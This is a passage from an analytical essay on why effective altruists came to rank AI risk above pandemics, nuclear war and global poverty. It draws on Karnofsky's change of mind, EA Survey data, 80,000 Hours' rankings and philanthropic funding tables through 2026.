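Karnofsky read the critics' reasons and judged them for himself, which prevents an informational cascade in the model described earlier. His change of mind can still look like one, because he already knew the arguments and was moved by how other people responded to them. He also treated expert opinion as evidence, and relied on it as much for his earlier scepticism as for his later concern.

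His account also suggests that a reputational cascade was ending. If researchers had privately doubted the field's complacency about AI risk but kept quiet to avoid ridicule, a respected book and a well-attended conference would have made it safer to speak. The evidence for this is second-hand, though, because it comes from Karnofsky's impressions of his friends' colleagues. This explanation also conflicts with his report that many of the book's points were new to researchers. Most of them had probably said nothing because they hadn't thought about the risk.

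Conversations in 2016 support that reading. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its existing circle to discuss its plans, making a special effort to find sceptics. By May it had spoken to 25. Most had not spent much time on the question, and those with views were generally supportive. The talks were confidential, which should have reduced social pressure. But Open Philanthropy planned to fund work in the researchers' field, which gave them a reason to be agreeable, and a few prominent people who were probably very sceptical declined to talk.

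Karnofsky himself describes something closer to a test. He had predicted that experts would produce strong counterarguments once they engaged with the subject, and they did not. How much this proves depends on how likely a good counterargument was to come out. Suppose he had started by thinking there was a 50% chance that one existed. If critics would have published it 80% of the time, its absence lowers that chance to

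(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6, or about 17%

If researchers would have published it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%. This second case is quite plausible, because researchers who thought AI risk absurd had little reason to review the book at length or travel to a conference on the subject.

I think the test was fair but weak. Karnofsky had publicly stated the question in June 2014, before the book and the conference, and the result surprised him. It was good evidence that experts had no well-known refutation, but it was not evidence that the danger was large. For that, he relied on the later work with his three advisers.

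### How independent was the decision?

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, describes moving from sceptic to advocate, both on AI risk and on funding effective altruist organisations. He had come to believe that no academic field had the relevant expertise on advanced AI. In his longer account, he wrote that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He also wrote there that in future he would be slower to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an idea, and would give more weight to arguments that attracted attention from the relevant effective altruists.

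He had reasons to trust the effective altruists more. They had raised AI risk early, and when Open Philanthropy investigated other causes they favoured, such as biosecurity and farm animal welfare, it found most of those causes outstanding. But it judged them by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which are the effective altruists' own tests, so the two groups were likely to agree whether or not the tests were good.

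Karnofsky had also become more open to simple, logical arguments with strange conclusions. His reading of history had persuaded him that thinkers such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued for women's rights and the abolition of slavery, had often reached the right conclusions by reasoning alone. This made him more willing to take AI risk seriously, but it would have made him more willing to take grey goo seriously too.

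Personal ties probably also helped. Beckstead argued with Karnofsky about existential risk in 2010, commented on the draft critique in 2012, and later worked at FHI. By 2016 he was Karnofsky's colleague and housemate. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a relatively minor influence, though people are poor judges of how much their friends have influenced them. He also listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations about the AI programme.

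On balance, the episode is better evidence for reasoned comparison than for a founder effect. Karnofsky resisted the idea for years, said what might change his mind, and then reversed a position he had defended in public. The large commitment of staff time came after the investigation. But the founders' circle supplied the arguments, the book and much of the advice, so the investigation was never fully independent of the people whose claims it examined.

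Karnofsky's shift towards AI up to 2015 was still partly independent, because he began as a sceptic. Open Philanthropy's later endorsements deserve less weight as independent evidence, because by then he had resolved to give extra weight to what effective altruists found convincing, and Open Philanthropy had begun to fund the growth of their movement.

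## What effective altruists ranked first, and why it changed

Karnofsky changed his mind inside an organisation where a few people set the priorities. Thousands of ordinary effective altruists also came to give AI higher priority, but more slowly. In 2015 they clearly ranked global poverty first, and they did not rank AI as highly until 2024.

The evidence comes from the EA Survey, which Rethink Charity and later the research group Rethink Priorities have run eight times since 2014. There was no survey in 2025, so the 2024 results are the latest.

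### Who answers the survey

Since 2015, respondents to the *EA Survey* have rated each cause from 1 to 5 according to how much effective altruists, not governments or the public, should prioritise it. A 1 means that the cause should get no resources, a 2 that it should get some but is not a priority, a 3 that it should get "significant resources", a 4 that it is a near-top priority, and a 5 that it is the top priority (Elsey and Moss, 2024). Respondents can give a 5 to several causes, and in 2019 about one in six of those who gave any 5s did so.

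There is no list of all effective altruists, so nobody can say how well the respondents represent them. Of the 2,078 respondents in 2024, more than two-thirds were men, three-quarters were white and about half were 31 or younger. Less engaged members probably answer less often, and people who have left the movement rarely answer at all. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022 but only about 1,850 in 2024, so any change in the ratings may be partly due to who stopped answering.

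### How AI caught up

Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize*, summarises the 2024 results for Rethink Priorities. The table shows the main ratings.

| Cause | Rated near-top or top priority | Rated top priority | Average rating since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | About 70% | 35% | Up |
| Global health and poverty | About 70% | 30% | No increase |
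| Biosecurity | 62% | 15% | Down |
| Animal welfare | About 55% | 21% | Up |
| Climate change | 35% | Not reported | Down |
| Mental health | 19% | 5% | Down |

AI's lead over other catastrophic risks is recent. In 2019, slightly more respondents chose climate change as the top priority than chose AI, according to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, even though 80,000 Hours had put AI first three years earlier. Global poverty was well ahead of both, with 62% rating it a top or near-top priority.

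The answer also depends on how the question groups the causes. When respondents in 2019 had to choose one of five broad areas, 41% chose the long-term future, more than any other area. A vote for the long-term future was not always a vote for AI. Most people who gave AI the top mark chose that area, but so did 55% of those who gave the top mark to biosecurity and 46% of those who gave it to climate change.

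Many effective altruists have supported biosecurity, but few have ranked it first. In 2019, 4% of respondents called it the top priority, as did 6% in 2020, the first year of COVID-19. In 2022, half of respondents rated it a near-top priority. Elsey and Moss also compared the causes in pairs, counting a tie as half a vote for each. Biosecurity came out about level with AI and global poverty, and beat nuclear security and climate change by about two to one.

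Accounts conflict on when nuclear security's ratings peaked. Elsey and Moss report that biosecurity and nuclear security both rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, perhaps because of COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Ballan dates the peak for most causes to around 2020 and lists "geopolitical shocks" among the likely reasons for the changes. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022 and the 2022 survey ran that November and December, so any effect of the war should first appear in its results. Moss also found that nuclear ratings had risen by 2022 among both highly engaged and less engaged members. The ratings therefore probably rose until 2022 and fell afterwards. The war may not have caused the rise, though, because AI and several other causes gained over the same two years.

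Climate change fell to its lowest average rating yet in 2024. Respondents were divided on it, with 35% rating it a top or near-top priority and 38% saying it should get few or none of the movement's resources.

AI's rating has climbed steadily since 2015. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the 2022 survey was already under way, so excitement about chatbots cannot explain most of the earlier rise, though it may have contributed to the increase between 2022 and 2024.

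### Changing minds or changing members

The average can rise because members change their minds, because new members hold different views, or because people who disagree leave.

The best evidence of persuasion comes from people who answered twice. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, used scrambled email addresses to match 184 people who took both the 2015 and the 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 came to see AI as a top or near-top priority and 7 stopped seeing it that way. The net gain was

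36 − 7 = 29 people, or 16% of the group

Global poverty had a net loss of 8 people and politics a net loss of 13.

All 184 had stayed in the movement, so the comparison leaves out anyone who left because they disliked the attention to AI. It also doesn't show what persuaded those who stayed. Between the two surveys, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority and 80,000 Hours moved it to the top of its list.

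Two years later the survey included a direct question about changes of mind. Rethink Charity found that 42% of respondents now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Among those who had switched, 57% had started with global poverty and 54% now chose the long-term future. As a share of all respondents, the people who had switched and now chose the long-term future were

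0.42 × 0.54 ≈ 23%

That is more than half of the 41% who chose it. By contrast, 84% of those who chose global poverty had never changed cause. People may misremember what they used to think, but the errors would have to be very large to explain this pattern.

In 2017, Hurford and Barnett found that about half of the effective altruists who had joined the movement by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority, and that later arrivals rated it lower. The enthusiasm for AI therefore did not come from newcomers. The early members may have joined because of global poverty and come to care about AI as they read and talked more, which is a common story within the movement, or they may have cared about AI from the beginning.

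Engagement is the strongest predictor in the survey of how people rate AI, ahead of age and gender. In 2022, Elsey and Moss found that 47% of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes (AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks), while 13% gave it only to global poverty or mental health. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26% and 31%.

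Highly engaged people made up 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022, which would have raised AI's average even if nobody had changed their mind. The effect was small, however. If highly engaged members rated AI a full point higher than the rest, the change in the mix would have added

(0.55 − 0.44) × 1 = 0.11 points

on a five-point scale. AI's rating also rose within both groups.

It is harder to say why engaged members favour AI. People count as highly engaged if, for example, they work for an organisation linked to the movement, and many jobs at these organisations are in AI safety. One reader of Elsey and Moss objected that someone equally committed to global health would often work elsewhere and so count as less engaged. Moss replied that people who had taken the movement's giving pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes, and the pledge does not depend on where someone works.

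Some members who disagreed drifted away. In 2019, differences over causes were the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in the movement. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another survey, from the winter of 2023–24, members' main complaints included disputes over causes and too much emphasis on AI. The movement's priorities also affect who joins. Almost a third of respondents to a supplementary survey that winter thought they would probably not have got involved if the movement had not worked on the causes they cared about. As effective altruism became better known for AI, it probably attracted more people who already agreed with that focus.

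Priorities also varied with group membership. Rethink Charity estimated that LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI the top rating compared with otherwise similar respondents. People who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future. These estimates are rough, and the models explained no more than about 15% of the differences between people. They also cannot show whether LessWrong convinced its readers or attracted people who were already worried about AI.

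Persuasion was probably the larger influence up to 2019, since so many people reported switching and the 2015–2017 comparison also suggests it. A founder effect alone is therefore unlikely to explain the views of ordinary members, most of whom did not start out prioritizing AI. But the writers who persuaded them may have inherited the priority from the founders.

### Beliefs that go with AI

In 2022, Elsey and Moss also asked people whether they agreed with several ideas common in the movement.

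| Idea | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I am comfortable supporting work with a low chance of a high impact | 66% | 19% |
| I am roughly risk-neutral, even if this makes it likelier that I achieve nothing | 37% | 41% |
| The movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

People who agreed with the first three ideas tended to rate AI higher and global poverty and climate change lower. Agreement with these ideas correlated much more weakly with ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security. Ballan reports that in 2024, people who rated AI highly were also more likely to reject deference to mainstream experts.

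The reason may be that people can support biosecurity without accepting as many assumptions. Pandemics have killed millions, public health experts want better defences, and even someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to support them. People are more likely to put AI first if they value future generations, accept a large chance of achieving nothing and trust an argument that many experts doubted. These links could arise because people choose a cause based on their beliefs, or because they pick up the beliefs and the cause together from the same friends and essays.

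AI's rating rose between 2022 and 2024 while agreement with longtermism fell very slightly, so longtermism cannot explain this latest rise. A more likely reason is that members now expect powerful AI soon. According to 80,000 Hours, AI and pandemics would plausibly remain the top problems for someone who expected transformative AI by 2030, even if that person ignored future generations.

### 80,000 Hours as adviser

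Many effective altruists learned how to compare causes from 80,000 Hours, whose own priorities changed several times. Its founders began with global health in 2009, then became interested in factory farming and then in future generations. 80,000 Hours credits researchers at FHI with introducing them to the last of these. It first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014 and has ranked AI first since 2016. AlphaGo's victory that year came much sooner than expected, and many researchers were predicting human-level AI within their lifetimes. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites the 2016 ranking as proof that 80,000 Hours was not reacting to ChatGPT.

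This history fits fairly well with the idea that effective altruists ranked risks by reasoned comparison, because the founders abandoned their original priority more than once. But FHI was involved, so the ranking was not independent of the people who had first warned about AI.

80,000 Hours went further in spring 2025, announcing in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its new effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Its staff thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. The organisation no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI, and expects its views on them to go out of date.

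Some effective altruists took this to mean that 80,000 Hours considered the comparison of causes finished. Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is a fair defence of specialising, but a ranking is weaker evidence once its makers stop studying the alternatives. For example, if someone discovered a cheap way to prevent nuclear war, the list might not change for years.

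80,000 Hours says it ranks AI first mainly because it assumes that AGI will be transformative and may come soon, that reducing existential risk matters most, that future generations count, and that uncertain projects are worth backing. Without all of these assumptions, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. If animals did not count either, global health might come first. The staff say they draw mainly on researchers and advisers who work on effective altruism, AI and existential risk, including Coefficient Giving, so people who reject the assumptions have little part in drawing up the list.

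AI has so far kept its rank as the field has grown, even though neglectedness is one of the tests. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks, and it still considers that far too few. It also thinks AGI might arrive sooner than it previously estimated, which makes the problem seem more urgent. Both reasons are legitimate, but they make it hard to say how many people would have to work on the risks before AI no longer ranked first.

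### Does AI make other causes pointless?

Some effective altruists now argue that if AGI is close, work on almost anything other than AI is a waste. They think AI will cure malaria and make factory farms obsolete if it goes well, and may kill everyone, including the people malaria charities have saved, if it goes badly. Even if neither happens, they expect the world to change so much that today's plans will be useless.

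Critics in the movement dispute each part of this argument. They argue that curing a disease takes more than intelligence, since patients lose access to effective HIV drugs when governments cut funding. AI could also make factory farming cheaper, and meat companies will use it to defend their interests. Meanwhile, global health work saves children who would otherwise die this year.

A risk of extinction reduces the value of other work less than people may assume. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a project whose benefits would all come after the danger still has 90% of its expected value, and one that saves lives now loses even less. The claim that today's plans will soon be obsolete also counts against much AI safety work, since researchers are studying systems that may soon be out of date.

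These replies show that other causes are not pointless, but an extra dollar could still do more good if spent on AI risk. To decide whether it would, people have to go back to comparing scale, neglectedness and solvability case by case.

### From takeover to rule by a few people

For years, the 80,000 Hours article on AI dealt mainly with systems that might pursue goals of their own. In June 2025, the organisation's *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* added power grabs by people who control advanced AI near the top of the list. One worry is that developers might give AI systems "secret loyalties", so that software used by government offices or the army would serve its makers. The same update merged nuclear weapons into the problem of great power conflict.

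80,000 Hours thought that work on power grabs might be even more important than work on AI takeover, largely because so few people were doing it. It also warned that the problem might prove less pressing once more people had studied it. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post by the person who wrote 80,000 Hours' article on the subject, reports little existing research. It also mentions a counterargument, that concentrated power might be the only way to prevent an AI takeover.

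In 2002, Bostrom had already listed rule by a few people with superintelligence as an existential risk, but the idea later received more attention. AI stayed at the top while one of the main reasons for putting it there changed. People may have been looking for new ways to defend a conclusion they already held. But we would also expect this change if AI is dangerous in several ways and people noticed some of them only as companies and governments began to rely on it.

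### Deference and hidden doubt

Most members do not want the movement to defer to mainstream experts, but they may still defer to one another. In the discussion of the 2022 results, Moss, who had studied the survey for years, guessed that much of the shift towards longtermist causes came from the support of effective altruism's "elites", and that this was partly independent of the effect of their money.

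The deference is at least incomplete. In the supplementary survey, Elsey and Moss asked about 600 people how they would divide the movement's resources. On average, respondents gave 30% to global health, 23% to AI and 16% to other existential risks. Attendees at a 2019 meeting of the movement's leaders had wanted more for AI and less for global health. One reader pointed out that organisers had rarely invited advocates of global health to that meeting, so the gap may partly reflect who was invited.

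The EA Survey also partially tests whether members are hiding doubts about AI to protect their reputations, as they would in a reputational cascade. It publishes only group results, which gives respondents less reason to hide their doubts, although about 90% of them log in or give an email address. Highly engaged members have the most to lose by offending colleagues and funders, yet they rate AI higher in the survey than other members do. This suggests that most of them sincerely believe in the priority, though they could still have adopted that belief because others held it, as in an informational cascade.

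Some doubters have also spoken openly. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at FHI, argued in a 2018 conference talk and a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny given their influence. He still thought the field worth working in, and his criticism evidently did not end his career, since he later became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. But an established researcher who questions the arguments while working on AI takes a smaller risk than a student who wants a first job in the field and doubts that it should be the top priority.

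## Pandemics and nuclear war: whether real disasters moved priorities

AI stayed at the top of 80,000 Hours' priority list through the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while effective altruists' ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security rose for a while and then fell. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) describes Russia's threats during the invasion as the first credible nuclear threats by a superpower in decades. If effective altruists ranked risks by how easily they could picture them, pandemics should have overtaken AI in 2020 and nuclear war should have done so in 2022.

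The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine come close to a natural experiment, because their causes had nothing to do with anyone's views on AI. But everyone lived through the pandemic, so there is no comparison group, and AI was also advancing. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable essays, a few months into the pandemic, and ChatGPT nine months after the invasion. Without this progress, AI risk might have fallen behind pandemics or nuclear war as a priority.

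### What Congress paid for after COVID-19

After COVID-19 began, President Biden repeatedly asked Congress for money to prepare for the next pandemic. The table's 2021 and 2022 figures come from Common Dreams (2021), Buntz (2021), KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) and the White House (2022). The later figures come from Healio (2024), Axios (2024) and CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

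| Date | Request or decision | Money for pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Biden's jobs plan | $30 billion over 4 years |
| September 2021 | White House preparedness plan | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years |
| September 2021 | First version of a large spending bill in the House | $15.8 billion |
| November 2021 | Later version of the same bill | $3 billion |
| March 2022 | Budget request for 2023 | $88.2 billion over 5 years |
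| December 2022 | Congress passes the PREVENT Pandemics Act | No major new funding |
| 2023 | Budget request for 2024 | $20 billion over 5 years |
| March 2024 | Spending deal in Congress | About $90 million in increases, while taking back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money |
| July 2026 | Health agencies' request for 2027–2029 | $53.3 billion over 3 years, including for chemical and nuclear emergencies |

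The $88.2 billion request included $40 billion for developing and making vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment. The White House wanted a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and enough doses for the whole country within 130. Only $1.8 billion, or 2%, was for biosafety and biosecurity, which include preventing laboratory accidents and the misuse of biology. But better masks and ventilation would also help against an engineered virus. Six months later, the White House's *First Annual Report on Progress Towards Implementation of AP3* (2022) called COVID-19 "a moderate pandemic" and asked for more investment.

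Congress responded to COVID-19 mostly with new rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, the 2022 law created a White House office to coordinate pandemic preparations. Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) reports that Republicans opposed new COVID-19 money because earlier bills had already provided billions. Tom Frieden, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, feared that lawmakers would now consider the subject closed until the next pandemic.

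Much of this history follows Downs's cycle of alarm and fading interest. By March 2024, Axios wrote, most of the country had "moved on from pandemics". But fading attention cannot explain why House Democrats cut the pandemic money in their own bill by four-fifths in autumn 2021, when COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day. They had to halve the cost of the whole bill, and preparation for a future disease was easier to cut than programmes people were already waiting for. Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group with ties to effective altruism, asked for another $2.5 billion for vaccines and drugs, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, but the bill died in the Senate.

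The mood of 2024 also fits social amplification theory, as an example of attenuation, but it is weak evidence for the theory because a lasting rise in spending would have fitted equally well, as amplification.

The Trump administration later tried to cut tens of billions of dollars from the health agencies. Faust (2026, *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*) reports that Congress rejected the administration's plan in 2025 and looked certain to do so again. The agencies' request for $53.3 billion came out during an Ebola outbreak in Africa and shortly after a hantavirus outbreak. If Congress keeps funding flat, the agencies will get about $20 billion.

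### Why COVID-19 changed donors' plans so little

Open Philanthropy had worked on biosecurity since 2015, and later wrote on its programme page that COVID-19 had "strengthened our resolve". But Karnofsky said in 2021 that the pandemic had not changed the biosecurity programme much, because its staff were preparing for something even worse. Other teams handled much of the emergency grantmaking. He had also been unsure whether a crisis that everyone was watching was the best or worst place for a donor to help.

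Behind this lies an argument that most pandemics would not end humanity. COVID-19 killed about

20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25%

of the world's population. A pandemic a hundred times as deadly would kill a quarter of humanity and leave six billion people alive. Killing everyone would be much harder still. Some people live in remote places, some would probably resist the infection, and others would hide from it. A disease also spreads more slowly as it runs out of people to infect.

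People who accepted this argument had little reason to rerank the risks in 2020. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey already thought that a deadly natural pandemic was likely this century and that extinction from one was very unlikely. COVID-19 was the kind of disaster they expected, though it could still have changed their minds about how well governments would cope with a worse one.

Many biosecurity specialists dispute the argument as it applies to engineered diseases. Someone designing a pathogen could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as a long symptomless period and a very high death rate, or could release several pathogens at once. Some scientists also worry about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to detect these bacteria.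 Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that more than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists human extinction among the possible results of a biological catastrophe.

Others reject extinction as the standard for ranking risks. For someone who gives most weight to people alive today, a pandemic that kills two billion is comparable to almost any other disaster, and its higher probability could make it the top priority. The survivors might also fail to rebuild.

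If extinction matters most, the argument is a good reason to rank AI above natural pandemics. It is a much weaker reason to rank AI above engineered pandemics, which is why 80,000 Hours now considers the two nearly tied. Their order depends on estimates of two disasters that have never happened.

Donors also had no reason to leave biosecurity on the grounds that it had become much less neglected. The $88.2 billion request would have added $17.6 billion a year to the $10 billion that 80,000 Hours estimates is spent annually on catastrophic pandemics. Spending would have nearly tripled, and an extra dollar would have done about a third as much good. Congress did not provide the money, so biosecurity stayed almost as neglected as before.

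AI's steady rank is therefore what we would expect if effective altruists had compared the risks by careful reasoning, but also if they had kept their founders' priorities, since the founders feared AI before the pandemic. That AI kept its rank through COVID-19 is evidence against the idea that effective altruists simply follow the most memorable disaster.

### The MacArthur Foundation leaves the nuclear field

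The largest change in philanthropic funding for nuclear security came before the disaster, and it was a decrease. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the biggest private foundations in the United States, had given the field $460 million over thirty years, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. From 2015 to 2020 it spent $100 million on a "Big Bet", a time-limited programme to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

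The foundation decided to leave at the end of 2020 and told its grantees in 2021. It set aside another $30 million for a final round of grants. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that it gave $130.2 million to 94 organisations in all.

Consultants had found in 2020 that grantees had developed credible policy ideas and helped keep rival governments talking. But the consultants saw no "line-of-sight" to the programme's goals, which included a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the programme, give the same reason for ending it and call the decision a hard one. Inside Philanthropy also reports an argument from within the foundation that it must end old programmes to make room for a wider range of grantees.

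In effect, the foundation judged that the problem was important but its money could not solve it. A donor can sensibly leave a growing danger for that reason. But a treaty within ten years is a demanding test, and a donor who applied it to AI in 2016 would probably have left that field too. Persbo and Seyle (2025) complain in *Reclaiming Relevance* that the foundation gave up instead of changing its goals. Their organisation, PAX sapiens, runs and funds nuclear work, so they have an interest in the matter.

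The MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the nuclear field more than a year before the invasion of Ukraine, and it did not reverse that decision when the war brought a nuclear crisis. It made its last grant decisions in June 2022, four months into the war. Its own *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) concluded that it had left "at a sensitive moment" and had been the largest foundation still in the field. Nearly half of the ten core organisations it supported at the end had found some replacement money.

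Foundations had been leaving international security for much longer. Persbo and Seyle cite a count of 75 foundations making grants in the field in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Those departures coincided with the end of the Cold War, when the danger seemed to be falling, but by 2022 it was rising. Toma's reasons include the war in Ukraine, a possible conflict over Taiwan, the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

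### How far the danger and the money should have moved nuclear war's rank

Toma estimates that private donors gave nuclear issues about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and has close ties to effective altruism, planned to give about $10 million a year. That would leave

47 − 15 + 10 = $42 million

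By the neglectedness test, MacArthur's exit alone would make an extra dollar worth 47 ÷ 32, or about 1.5 times as much as before. Longview's money lowers that to 47 ÷ 42, or about 1.1 times. Both changes are small compared with the tenfold differences in spending between causes. Counting government nuclear spending, which Toma puts at $63.4 billion a year for the US, would make them smaller, although much of that money goes on the weapons themselves.

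A crisis can also change an estimate for the century less than people might expect. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is normally 0.5% a year. Over a hundred years it is

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 39%

If a war in Europe triples the yearly risk of nuclear war for three years, the risk over the century rises only to about 41%. If the same war shows that leaders are more willing to use nuclear weapons than previously thought, and the true risk is 1% every year, the risk over the century is 63%. The invasion should therefore have raised people's estimates a lot only if they took it as evidence about the whole century. Even then, people who ranked risks by the chance of extinction would have kept nuclear war below AI if they expected billions of people to survive it.

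Toma expected MacArthur's exit to cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" and urged new donors to step in. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, runs the fund that helped pay for Toma's report. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, to help run its programme.

The main joint effort by funders came three years into the war. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million from Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie, by then the largest private funder in the field, promised up to $4 million of it over two years. The full $10.2 million is less than MacArthur used to give in an average year.

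The consortium's first open round drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) reports that 12 projects received a total of $5.44 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the proposals that consortium members considered promising would have cost over $68 million, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount.

The threat of nuclear war dominated the news in 2022, yet MacArthur, the field's biggest donor, continued to withdraw, and the funding that replaced it was small and slow to arrive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that vivid events alone set donors' priorities. Longview and Founders Pledge entered the field as others left, as one would expect of donors who favor neglected causes. The war may also have encouraged them, since it began while the field was still adjusting to MacArthur's decision.

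### AI in the case for biosecurity and nuclear work

After 2023, donors working on the rival risks increasingly justified that work by pointing to what AI might do. The change is clearest in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's older programme page stressed the damage done by COVID-19. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, stresses technological risks and points out that it started five years before that pandemic. Its 2026 call for proposals warns of mirror bacteria and "viruses engineered with AI tools", and the announcement of the call argues that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons.

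Biosecurity funding rose sharply alongside this argument. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. The emergency phase of COVID-19 was over by 2024, so the pandemic does not easily explain a fivefold rise in the next two years. Worry about AI explains the rise better, which shows that the funder would move money towards a rival risk when its estimate of the danger changed.

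The British government has made a similar connection. In October 2026 it put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to their models.

The risks from AI and pandemics are linked because an AI system that can help a scientist design a drug may also help someone design a pathogen. Berger reported in March 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had said their models were approaching the companies' own risk thresholds for helping with biological weapons.

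Pandemic defences have changed less than the reasons for funding them. Coefficient Giving funds work on affordable respirators, genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, and ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms. In 2022 the White House requested money for much the same things and barely mentioned AI. Most of these defences would work against a natural virus, a laboratory accident or a weapon designed with AI. An applicant with a better respirator design can therefore honestly present it as a response to any of the three, and has good reason to choose the one donors fear most.

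Nuclear work has also moved toward AI, though less far. In 2022, Toma was already citing Robichaud's warning that a nuclear war could push frightened governments to rely on AI in dangerous ways. Longview's nuclear fund now gives particular attention to how AI affects nuclear weapons, including through automated targeting. A later set of grants from Carnegie Corporation of New York funds research on AI and space as well as training for nuclear specialists.

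One interpretation, drawn from agenda-setting research, is that pandemics and nuclear war stayed on the agenda, but people began to describe them in relation to AI because AI was getting more attention. That could happen whether or not AI had made either threat more likely, so the change in language alone is poor evidence about the danger.

It also makes any count of "AI" money against "bio" money unreliable. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI safety team spent roughly $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do, and some of these measure whether AI can help create a pandemic. The $168 million it gave to AI safety that year was 5.6 times its biosecurity spending. If the whole $25 million counted as biosecurity, the ratio would be

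(168 − 25) ÷ (30 + 25) = 2.6

That overstates the correction, because many of the tests had nothing to do with biology, but it shows how much a single label can matter. The opposite confusion also occurs. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, includes in its list *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* $2.17 million for a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks in general, although the grant itself is labeled AI risk.

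Estimates of AI risk and pandemic risk overlap. If someone uses AI to design a virus that kills a billion people, the deaths belong in both categories. A person who ranks AI above pandemics may be thinking partly of such a virus, and anyone who adds separate estimates for the two risks will count it twice.

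## Where the money went, and what the FTX collapse shows

Donors took years to act on the idea that AI should come first. Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, but in 2019 donors in effective altruism still gave slightly more to biosecurity ($41 million) than to AI risk ($40 million), and AI pulled far ahead only later.

The table compares yearly grants for AI with those for other low-probability threats. Coefficient Giving published its own figures for 2024 onwards, and most of the other figures are outsiders' tallies of public grant records. The donors covered and the definition of AI work vary between rows, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. A dash means a missing figure.

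| Year | Whose grants | AI risk | Biosecurity | Other catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy (first large AI grant) | $1.2 million | – | – |
| 2019 | Effective altruist donors together | $40 million | $41 million | $11 million |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund, February to August | About $32 million | – | – |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | About $46 million | – | – |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30 million | – | – |
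| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | $30 million | – |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $65 million | – |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29.4 million | $2.6 million | $0.2 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by early September | – |

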